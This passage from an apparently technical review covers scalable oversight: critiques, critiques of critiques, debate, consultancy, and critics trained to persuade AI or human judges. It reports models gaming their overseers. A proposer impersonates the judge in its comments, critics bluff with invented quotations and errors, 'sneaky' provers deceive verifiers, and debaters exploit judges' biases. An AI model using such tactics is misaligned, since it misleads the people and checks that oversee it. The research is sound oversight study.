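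The objection is correct about what the experiment tested. Under the instructions, the exchange was a collaborative review, the critic was supposed to agree with any reasonable solution, and neither model had a reason to mislead the judge. The ablation compares one critique with a longer discussion between the same two reviewers. That is good evidence for anyone who wants to use a free critic to label answers today, because it tests that use. It can't establish that one critique would match a debate between opponents who each gain from deceiving the judge, where false objections could be much more common and much harder to recognise.

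## What does a critique of a critique add in practice?

On code and grid puzzles, letting the proposer reply to a free critic hardly changed the judge's verdicts. But another model or a person, with no answer to defend, can also critique the critique. Some researchers expect this to help because they think a critique is easier to judge than the answer it discusses, and a critique of a critique is easier still.

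Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the common view that checking work is easier than producing it. A critique is also a piece of work, so checking it should be easier than writing it, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. In their example, a reviewer of a long proof has less to do once a critic has picked out the key steps.

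This hypothesis should hold when a critique names a flaw, but not when it endorses the answer. To judge the claim that step 7 divides by zero, a reviewer only has to look at step 7. To confirm the claim that a proof is sound, the reviewer has to go through the whole proof, which is as hard as judging the answer directly.

The closest counterpart in debate is the rebuttal, which differs in several ways.

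| | Rebuttal in a debate | Independent critique of a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The proposer, or the debater on its side | Another person or model, or a fresh run of the critic |
| Must it defend the original answer? | Usually | No |
| Can it point out a flaw that the critic missed? | The writer has no reason to | Yes |
| Can the judge reject both sides? | Not if the judge has to pick a winner | Yes |

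The third row matters most when a critic wrongly endorses a bad answer. The proposer gains nothing by correcting that mistake, so only an independent reviewer would point it out.

### People reviewing people

Wen and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on people. One person answered a multiple-choice question and explained the answer. Another read two such answers, wrote a critique of them and chose an answer. A reviewer then read both answers and two critiques, and also chose an answer. The critics could side with either answer, both or neither, so their critiques were more comparisons of the answers than claims of a specific flaw.

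The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They answered 64 questions in each of five subjects, with a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question. A review of two critiques requires five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the review), so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took the same effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

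| Subject | One answer | One critique | One review of two critiques | Vote among five answers | Vote among critiques, same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

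On average, a critic was 11 points more accurate than someone answering alone, and a reviewer was almost 5 points more accurate than a critic. Much of the reviewer's advantage comes from the extra work, though. When the same effort went into collecting another critique and taking a vote among the critiques, the reviewer's average advantage was 1.6 points, or one question in 64.

Wen and colleagues also compared reviewers with a simple vote among the two answers and two critiques they saw. The reviewers scored 3 to 9 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that reviewing produces new insight. But the vote gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques. It scored lower than a single critique in all five subjects, so a reviewer could have beaten it by copying either critic.

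Reviewing took less time than critiquing in four of the five subjects (e.g. 10.3 minutes instead of 13.9 for Chinese reading), and reviewers were at least as confident as critics in every subject. This supports the claim that reviewing is easier. However, the researchers measured whether people got the original question right, not whether they correctly judged the critiques, so a reviewer who ignored both critiques and worked out the answer would count as a success for the method.

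In two subjects, participants also reviewed the reviews. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.2% in English reading (four more correct answers) and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics (two more). These scores were also 3.9 and 2.6 points higher than those of the best votes at equal effort. This is the most favourable evidence that a critique of a critique helps, but it comes from only 128 questions.

### People reviewing models

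Next, Wen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B write the answers and critiques. They used harder mathematics and English questions, on which the models were more accurate than the participants. The participants now acted as judges, so the results show how much each layer of model-written criticism helps.

| Questions, model | Person alone | With two answers | Also with two critiques | Also with two critiques of those critiques |
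|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing two model answers raised accuracy by 23 points on average. Adding critiques raised it another 2.3 points, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it by 0.4 points. The samples were small enough that a modest benefit could easily have been missed, but the results show no sign of the steady improvement that the hypothesis predicts.

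Wen and colleagues instead emphasise that in 10 of 12 cases, people were more accurate than the model had been at the previous level, so they could improve on the judgements of a model that outperformed them. This was easier because the researchers had removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. If a model always gets a question wrong, its answers and critiques may all repeat the same mistake, and a judge who depends on them has little chance of noticing.

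Models did worse than people in the reviewer's role. Most of the models tested barely improved on their first answers by critiquing them, or by critiquing those critiques. When Qwen2.5-14B reviewed one right and one wrong critique, it chose the right answer 55.7% of the time, hardly better than picking one at random. When both critiques were wrong, it was free to reject both, but it found the right answer only 1.6% of the time. These models are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

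### Does it matter that nobody has to win?

Wen and colleagues say their method differs from debate because it isn't zero-sum, since the judge can reject both sides or accept an answer they agree on. But whether a game is zero-sum depends on what its players gain and lose, not on the judge's options. In these experiments, the critics gained nothing by persuading the next reviewer. The guidelines told human critics to put clear reasoning ahead of getting the answer right, and the researchers only prompted the models. So the results describe cooperative reviewers, like the free critics on code and grids.

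Whether critics would compete in training depends on how the developer rewards them. A developer with a reliable answer key can reward every critic that gives the right answer, but it also has much less need for critics. Without a key, the reward has to come from the next reviewer. If that reviewer compares two critiques and rewards the better one, each critic gains at the other's expense and has the same incentives as a debater. Letting the reviewer reject both critiques would change this only when neither critic wins. Irving and colleagues' original debate also allowed both agents to give the same answer, so agreement isn't unique to recursive critique.

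### Do the alleged errors exist?

A critic can reach the right verdict by inventing a flaw. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a model to write mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the company trained a critic to assess proofs and another model, called a meta-verifier, to check the critic.

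1. Experts score a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error.
2. The critic reads a proof, lists any errors and predicts the experts' score.
3. Experts rate the critic's reports, and the checker learns to judge whether the alleged errors exist and justify the critic's score.
4. The critic trains again, with the checker's rating as part of its reward.
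5. The proposer trains to write proofs that the critic scores highly.
6. The improved proposer writes proofs with subtler errors, which the developers use to train the critic further.

If the critic follows the required format, its reward is

```
without the checker   1 − |critic's score − experts' score|
with the checker      (1 − |critic's score − experts' score|) × checker's rating
```

Suppose the seventh step of a proof is wrong and the experts give the proof a 0. A critic that also gives it a 0 but blames the third step, which is fine, earns the full reward of 1 without a checker, but earns nothing if a checker rates its report 0.

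The checker also rates the proposer's assessment of its own proof. Before this training, the proposer tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. The new reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A proposer with a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if its self-assessment correctly explains the flaw. It gets nothing if the self-assessment rates the proof as sound or gives an invented reason for the failure.

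Adding the checker raised the average rating of the critic's reports on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. This fits the finding that replies don't change verdicts, but it also shows that a measure based only on verdicts can miss an improvement in the critiques.

The size of that improvement is uncertain because the checker produced the ratings of 0.85 and 0.96. A critic that learned to allege errors the checker wrongly accepts would also score higher. Expert ratings of reports from before and after the change would be much better evidence.

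According to the experts who graded its proofs, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are impressive evidence for the training loop as a whole, but Shao and colleagues report no contest results for a model trained without the checker, so we can't tell how much the checker contributed.

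Critiquing the critiques probably helped, because the final search would rarely have accepted a sound proof if the critic often invented errors. For the hardest problems, the model wrote many proofs and 64 critiques of each, and it could stop early only when a proof passed all 64. If the critic independently invented an error in 5% of its reports, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. At 1%, it would pass 53% of the time. The proofs of every fully solved problem passed all 64, so the critic must rarely have invented errors in those proofs, although the search also favoured proofs that the critic rated highly.

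Li and colleagues call this method "debate-like". It has layers of criticism, as debate does, but it is closer to editing because its incentives differ. Nobody defends the proof against the critic, and the checker is trained to match expert ratings rather than to beat an opponent.

### Checking objections and searching for missed errors

The same team later replaced human scoring with an automatic procedure. The critic writes several independent reports on each proof. If a report alleges an error, the checker examines it several times, and the report counts only if most checks support it. The proof receives the lowest score that appears in enough valid reports. If no report contains a confirmed error, the proof receives full marks. The team sends unclear cases to experts or discards them.

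The checker never examines a report that finds nothing wrong, so Shao and colleagues rely on additional reports to catch errors that one report misses. This matches the limit of the hypothesis, because an endorsement, unlike an alleged error, gives the checker nothing specific to check. They say that checking alleged errors is easier than finding them, that models learn to check from fewer examples, and that the automatic scores agreed well with experts, but they give no figures for any of these claims.

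*CAPE* (2025) uses the same three-part reward and has a checker remove each alleged issue that it classifies as invented. The paper reports that the share of invented issues fell from 19% to 4%. Whether this is an improvement overall also depends on how many genuine issues the checker removed, since a checker that rejected nearly everything could produce a similar fall.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes objections easier to check. Its instructions require the critic to quote the faulty passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure undermines the conclusion. A critic that claims a justification is missing has to identify what remains unproved rather than just write "not shown". *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a model to compare a critic's alleged errors with the known ones, so it can measure how often a critic is right for the wrong reason. This comparison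 is useful for testing critics, but it can't be used to supervise answers whose errors aren't already known.

None of this shows that checking a critique is better than asking for more critiques. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *ScalePRM*. They had one model label every step of about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and trained a smaller model on the labels. They then tested the smaller model on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

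| Source of the training labels | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check of each solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Majority verdict of 16 checks | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority verdict of 16 checks, then a critique of the chosen check | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority vote of 16 checks on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Adding a critique after the vote on the verdict raised one score by 0.3 points and lowered the other by 1.3. Voting on every step did better in both cases. A critique without a vote improved on a single check by at least 1.9 points and took three model calls instead of 16, so it may be the better choice when calls are limited. The model also critiqued its own work without special training, unlike DeepSeek's checker. As with the human reviewers, repeated independent judgements could provide most of the benefit.

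### When is another level worth having?

Suppose a judge has read one critique of each of 100 answers. Let F be the number of sound answers it rejects and T the number of flawed answers it rejects. A checker now reviews the objections behind those rejections. It exposes a share h of the objections to sound answers, but wrongly dismisses a share m of the objections to flawed ones. If the judge follows the checker, then

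```
change in right decisions per 100 answers  =  F × h − T × m
```

The table applies a fairly good checker (h = 75%, m = 10%) to the earlier example of a forced critic with 30 flawed answers in 100, and to the single-critique results from Elasky and colleagues.

| Critic | Sound answers rejected (F) | Flawed answers rejected (T) | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced critic in the earlier example | 28 | 24 | +18.6 |
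| Free critic, Qwen on code | 3.4 | 18 | +0.7 |
| Free critic, Opus on grids | 0.8 | 20 | −1.4 |
| Free critic, Gemini on grids | 0 | 28 | −2.8 |

The same checker would make the forced critic very useful instead of harmful, but it would either make no difference to the free critics or make them slightly worse. Elasky and colleagues note that their critics erred mainly by endorsing wrong answers. Checking objections can't correct those mistakes, and a proposer has no reason to correct them, but another independent critic might.

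Another level of critique should also help when the judge can't check an objection, such as the claim that no route works in a particular flood, but can check a reply to it. It is less likely to help a judge who misreads valid critiques, as the judge often did in Kenton and colleagues' failed logic debates.

Checking critiques matters more in training, because a critique then does more than influence one verdict. In DeepSeek's search, the model rewrites a proof after reading a critique of it, so an invented error can lead it to change a correct step. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) similarly found that when a weak model's critiques guided a stronger model's revisions, reliable improvement depended on the quality of the critiques. Its method therefore filters critiques before training on them.

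Votes may also be less reliable in training than on fixed answers. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions, it at first improved as much as a model trained with the correct answers. After 150 steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to produce identical wrong answers. A separate checker doesn't create that incentive, but training against one gives the model an incentive to write whatever the checker approves.

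The most useful missing experiment would compare a reply from the proposer, a critique from an independent checker and a second critique of the answer. The proposer, critic and judge would stay the same throughout, and each option would get the same amount of compute. The experiment would include both forced and free critics, and experts would decide whether each alleged error is real. For training, the simplest test would be to run DeepSeek's loop with and without the checker and have experts grade the resulting proofs.

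## Do debate's incentives survive when critics are trained to persuade?

Most of the critics described so far followed a prompt or imitated people, so they had little chance to learn which objections would fool a judge. Debate's guarantees concern players who have learned this, because they describe an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy. Most of them also assume a judge that never makes a mistake. Real judges do make mistakes, and training a critic on a judge's approval pushes it towards whichever objection the judge is most likely to accept.

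### When does it pay to object?

Suppose that a free critic earns 1 if the judge accepts its objection and 0 otherwise, including when it stays silent. It can't lose by objecting, so training will turn it into a forced critic. The developer could discourage this by charging a penalty k for each rejected objection. If the judge accepts the objection with probability p, then

```
expected reward for objecting       =  p − k (1 − p)
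expected reward for staying silent  =  0
object only if                         p > k / (1 + k)
```

With k = 3, the critic objects only if it expects the judge to be more than 75% likely to accept the objection. The judge in the earlier example accepted 80% of objections to flawed answers and 40% of objections to sound ones, so the critic would object to flawed answers and not to sound ones.

| Penalty k | Acceptance needed | Objects to flawed answers (80%)? | Objects to sound answers (40%)? |
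|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | Above 33% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Above 75% | Yes | No |
| 5 | Above 83% | No | No |

The critic with k = 3 behaves perfectly, but only because true objections happen to persuade this judge more often. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is flawed. If the critic discovers that bold type and an invented quotation get its false objections accepted 80% of the time too, it will object to every answer, and no penalty can make it object only to the flawed ones. The same critic will not report a real flaw if it is so subtle that the judge accepts a correct explanation of it only half the time.

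A reply from the proposer changes p. Suppose it leads the judge to reject 75% of the false objections it would have accepted, and 10% of the true ones. The acceptance rates then fall to 10% for false objections and 72% for true ones. Even the critic that had learned to get 80% of its false objections accepted now gets only 20% accepted, so it again scores better by objecting mainly to flawed answers. The developer would have to lower the penalty, though, because at k = 3 the critic would now never object.

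Letting the proposer reply helps only if replies defeat false objections more often than true ones. Suppose a critic would persuade the judge 80% of the time without a reply, whether or not the answer is flawed. If the proposer has also learned to persuade and can talk the judge out of 75% of both true and false objections, the critic succeeds 20% of the time in either case. The benefit of a reply therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' starting claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

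A critic that always objects can still help train the proposer. If the judge hears no critic and accepts everything, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from the verdicts. With the critic from the table and no penalty, the judge accepts 60% of sound answers and 20% of flawed ones, so a sound answer is three times as likely to be rewarded. When 30% of answers are flawed, this critic makes the judge less accurate than accepting everything would, but the proposer can still learn from the difference in reward. That difference disappears if the critic's false objections become as persuasive as its true ones.

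### More persuasive debaters and consultants

The first large test of persuasion, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), selected persuasive arguments instead of training models to write them. Models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In other setups, a second model critiqued the argument before it was revised. The judges couldn't read the story the arguments were about, but software marked which quotations from it were genuine.

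When more persuasive models debated copies of themselves, the judge became more accurate. Persuasiveness helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. The figures for consultancy were 54% and 78%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges with no adviser.

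Part of the fall in accuracy under consultancy follows from arithmetic. An assigned consultant is wrong half the time, so if the judge sides with it in a share w of cases, and w is at least one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w. Arnesen and colleagues report that their judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy below 60% however good the arguments are. Debate has no such limit because one side's win is the other side's loss. With a forced critic and no opponent, the limit depends on the proposer. If the critic always persuades the judge, the judge rejects every answer and is right only about the flawed ones, which could be 30% of answers or 3%.

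The debaters in this study were restricted in how they could persuade judges. The researchers limited the length of arguments because model judges favoured longer ones, and pointed out that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story. They also noted that their models already tended towards honesty from earlier training, so the results may not hold for deceptive models.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches and played out the debate from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned to be less agreeable. Over training, debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and consultants went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half.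 Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with debate training (p < 10⁻⁶) and didn't improve with consultancy training.

The speeches changed in ways that help to explain this. Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, also judged the speeches. Win rates with GPT-4o and the training judge correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so consultants seem to have learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

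Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond, as after two-turn debates. They suggest that an unsupported claim stands out when the judge can compare it with a better supported one. If so, a critic of a full worked solution has some of a debater's incentives, not just a consultant's, even when nobody replies to it. This is an inference from one small model and one kind of question, and the experiment did not involve training a critic.

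### Critics trained on human ratings

OpenAI had trained such a critic earlier in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code written by ChatGPT.

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one.
2. They compare several critiques of that code and rate them, knowing which bugs are there.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings.
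4. The critic trains to score well with the reward model.

A critic can't gain much reward by misleading the rater about the inserted bug, since the rater already knows about it. This makes the ratings a better reward than the approval of a judge who doesn't know the answer, though the rater can still believe a false claim about another bug. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspected that this was because raters agreed less about the critiques.

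On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per review. But the models also made many more trivial complaints than people did and invented more bugs. Training reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

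McAleese and colleagues could adjust how much the critic complained by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

```
score  =  reward model's rating  +  λ × number of passages criticised
```

An extra objection raises the score if it lowers the rating by less than λ, so raising λ works like lowering the penalty k. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. Without this search, the critic made fewer false claims but sometimes missed more bugs than ChatGPT did. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques improved on this trade-off, catching about as many bugs as the critic alone while reporting fewer false ones. Nobody knew which balance would train the best proposer, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting.

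CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The difference probably reflects real errors that people had missed, but the 24% figure covers only answers the critic flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers that a minor problem was serious.

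Persuasive skills learned against a model can work on people too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that would fool them. As training progressed, people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same kind of training therefore produced clearer solutions or more effective deception, depending on what was rewarded. Rewarding a critic only for accepted objections creates an incentive to learn both clear explanation and deception.

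A critic trained to persuade could exploit people's weaknesses. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's arguments exploited a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, while other judges did so in 119 of 188. Of the judges whose written explanations alluded to the bias, 8 of 13 still chose that debater, about the same share as among those who mentioned no flaw. Judges who identified a flaw in the reasoning chose that debater in 9 of 19 cases. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a general warning about manipulation would protect judges less than a specific mistake to check for.

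### Training the proposer and the critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the two-step game. The researchers trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer eight times and stayed fixed during training. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

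Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later collapse matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

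The critic behaved much as the payoff calculation predicts for a critic with no penalty. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but late in training it rarely did. It learned the same behavior even under a version of its instructions that asked it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. The proposer's accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the critic was useful for training even though its stance had become nearly useless for judging whether an answer was right.

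The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If the critic wins whether or not the answer is correct, the proposer has no incentive to answer correctly. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, and the researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

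The rebuttal mattered when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply kept the judge more reliable, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and one critique. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a reply.

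Replies hardly changed the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but the critics were untrained and rarely bluffed, so the replies had little to expose. Replies become more valuable as critics get better at bluffing and judges get worse at noticing it.

Other experiments from 2026 are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way and also made the proposer more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, which made exploitation of the judge worse. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of the problems, and limited how long it could reason. That may partly explain the different result, but so may the choice of models or the rules of the game. Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of several outputs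 instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

These results don't show why the critic helps. It might let the judge verify answers it couldn't verify alone, as in the complexity results, or it might just stop the proposer from exploiting the weaknesses of a judge that never learns. The impersonations disappeared once there was a critic, which suggests the second explanation. Training the judge on the same kinds of exchange, with and without a critic, would help distinguish the two. If a trained judge did equally well without a critic, the critic would mainly have been compensating for poor judging.

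### What would a safety case need?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for models trained by debate, and concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on a trusted reward signal and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. A critic-only scheme, in which no one replies to the critic, could meet some of these requirements.

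A critic-only scheme can have a trusted reward signal if something other than the judge's approval confirms the flaw. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic predicts where an answer fails, and an external validator checks whether it does, which for code means running a test. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the critic when a fixed proposer uses its feedback to write better code. Neither scheme rewards a critic for bluffing a judge. DeepSeek's second critic for proofs serves a similar purpose, though it can also make mistakes. But when only a judge's opinion is available, as with an essay or a research plan, the critic-only scheme lacks a trusted reward signal unless the judge is already hard to fool.

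Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Voudouris and colleagues found that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, combining people's votes by weight raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), but no way of combining model judges helped significantly. The debaters weren't trained against these juries, so it isn't known how long the benefit would last if they were.

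Training converges more easily when only the critic is trained, because with fixed answers it is an ordinary optimisation problem with no opponent whose strategy keeps changing. Unfortunately, the critic converges on the most persuasive objection. Training a proposer at the same time gives persuasion a purpose, but the two models could keep cycling through strategies in response to each other. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by pitting each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and the reverse. Both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycles. That is good evidence of stability, but two players can also become stable without either finding its best strategy.

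Debate's incentives also depend on what the players optimise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a responder, the counterpart of a critic, that minimises its worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard a responder that never looks for a flaw is as good as any other. Minimising regret, the loss compared with the best available strategy, avoids this problem because a responder that overlooks a flaw does worse than one that finds it. In one of the paper's examples, the protocol makes many mistakes when the players minimise worst-case loss and few when they minimise regret.

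Exploration means that the models have to try good strategies before training can reward them. If a critic would write the decisive objection once in 10,000 attempts, a run that samples 64 critiques of the answer has about a 0.6% chance of including it. Training the proposer and critic together can help, because a changing proposer keeps giving the critic new mistakes to find. In RLAC, a critic that didn't adapt produced ever more similar tests, and the proposer learned to avoid them without really fixing its bugs. The proposer solved 92.1% of problems with that critic and 93.3% with one that kept learning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than none.

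A critic has to get the judge to accept a flaw as well as find it. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic on fixed solutions, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy. More exploration by the critic can't fully make up for a judge that fails to recognise a good objection.

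Training can also correct some bad starting strategies. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weaker judge kept inventing errors throughout training because this worked, but the proposer still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic. But these models were following a prompt, and a model that had learned to pursue a different outcome might be harder to correct.

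Handling obfuscated arguments is the hardest requirement for a critic-only scheme to meet. If the proposer writes out its whole argument, or the conclusion can survive a few false steps, a critic can use the methods described earlier. Otherwise, the critic may correctly identify an answer as wrong and still lose. Training the critic on approval adds a second danger, because it can write obfuscated objections, and without a reply nobody has a reason to look for the faulty step. The 150-word limit blocks the longest of these objections, but it also blocks longer explanations of subtle errors.
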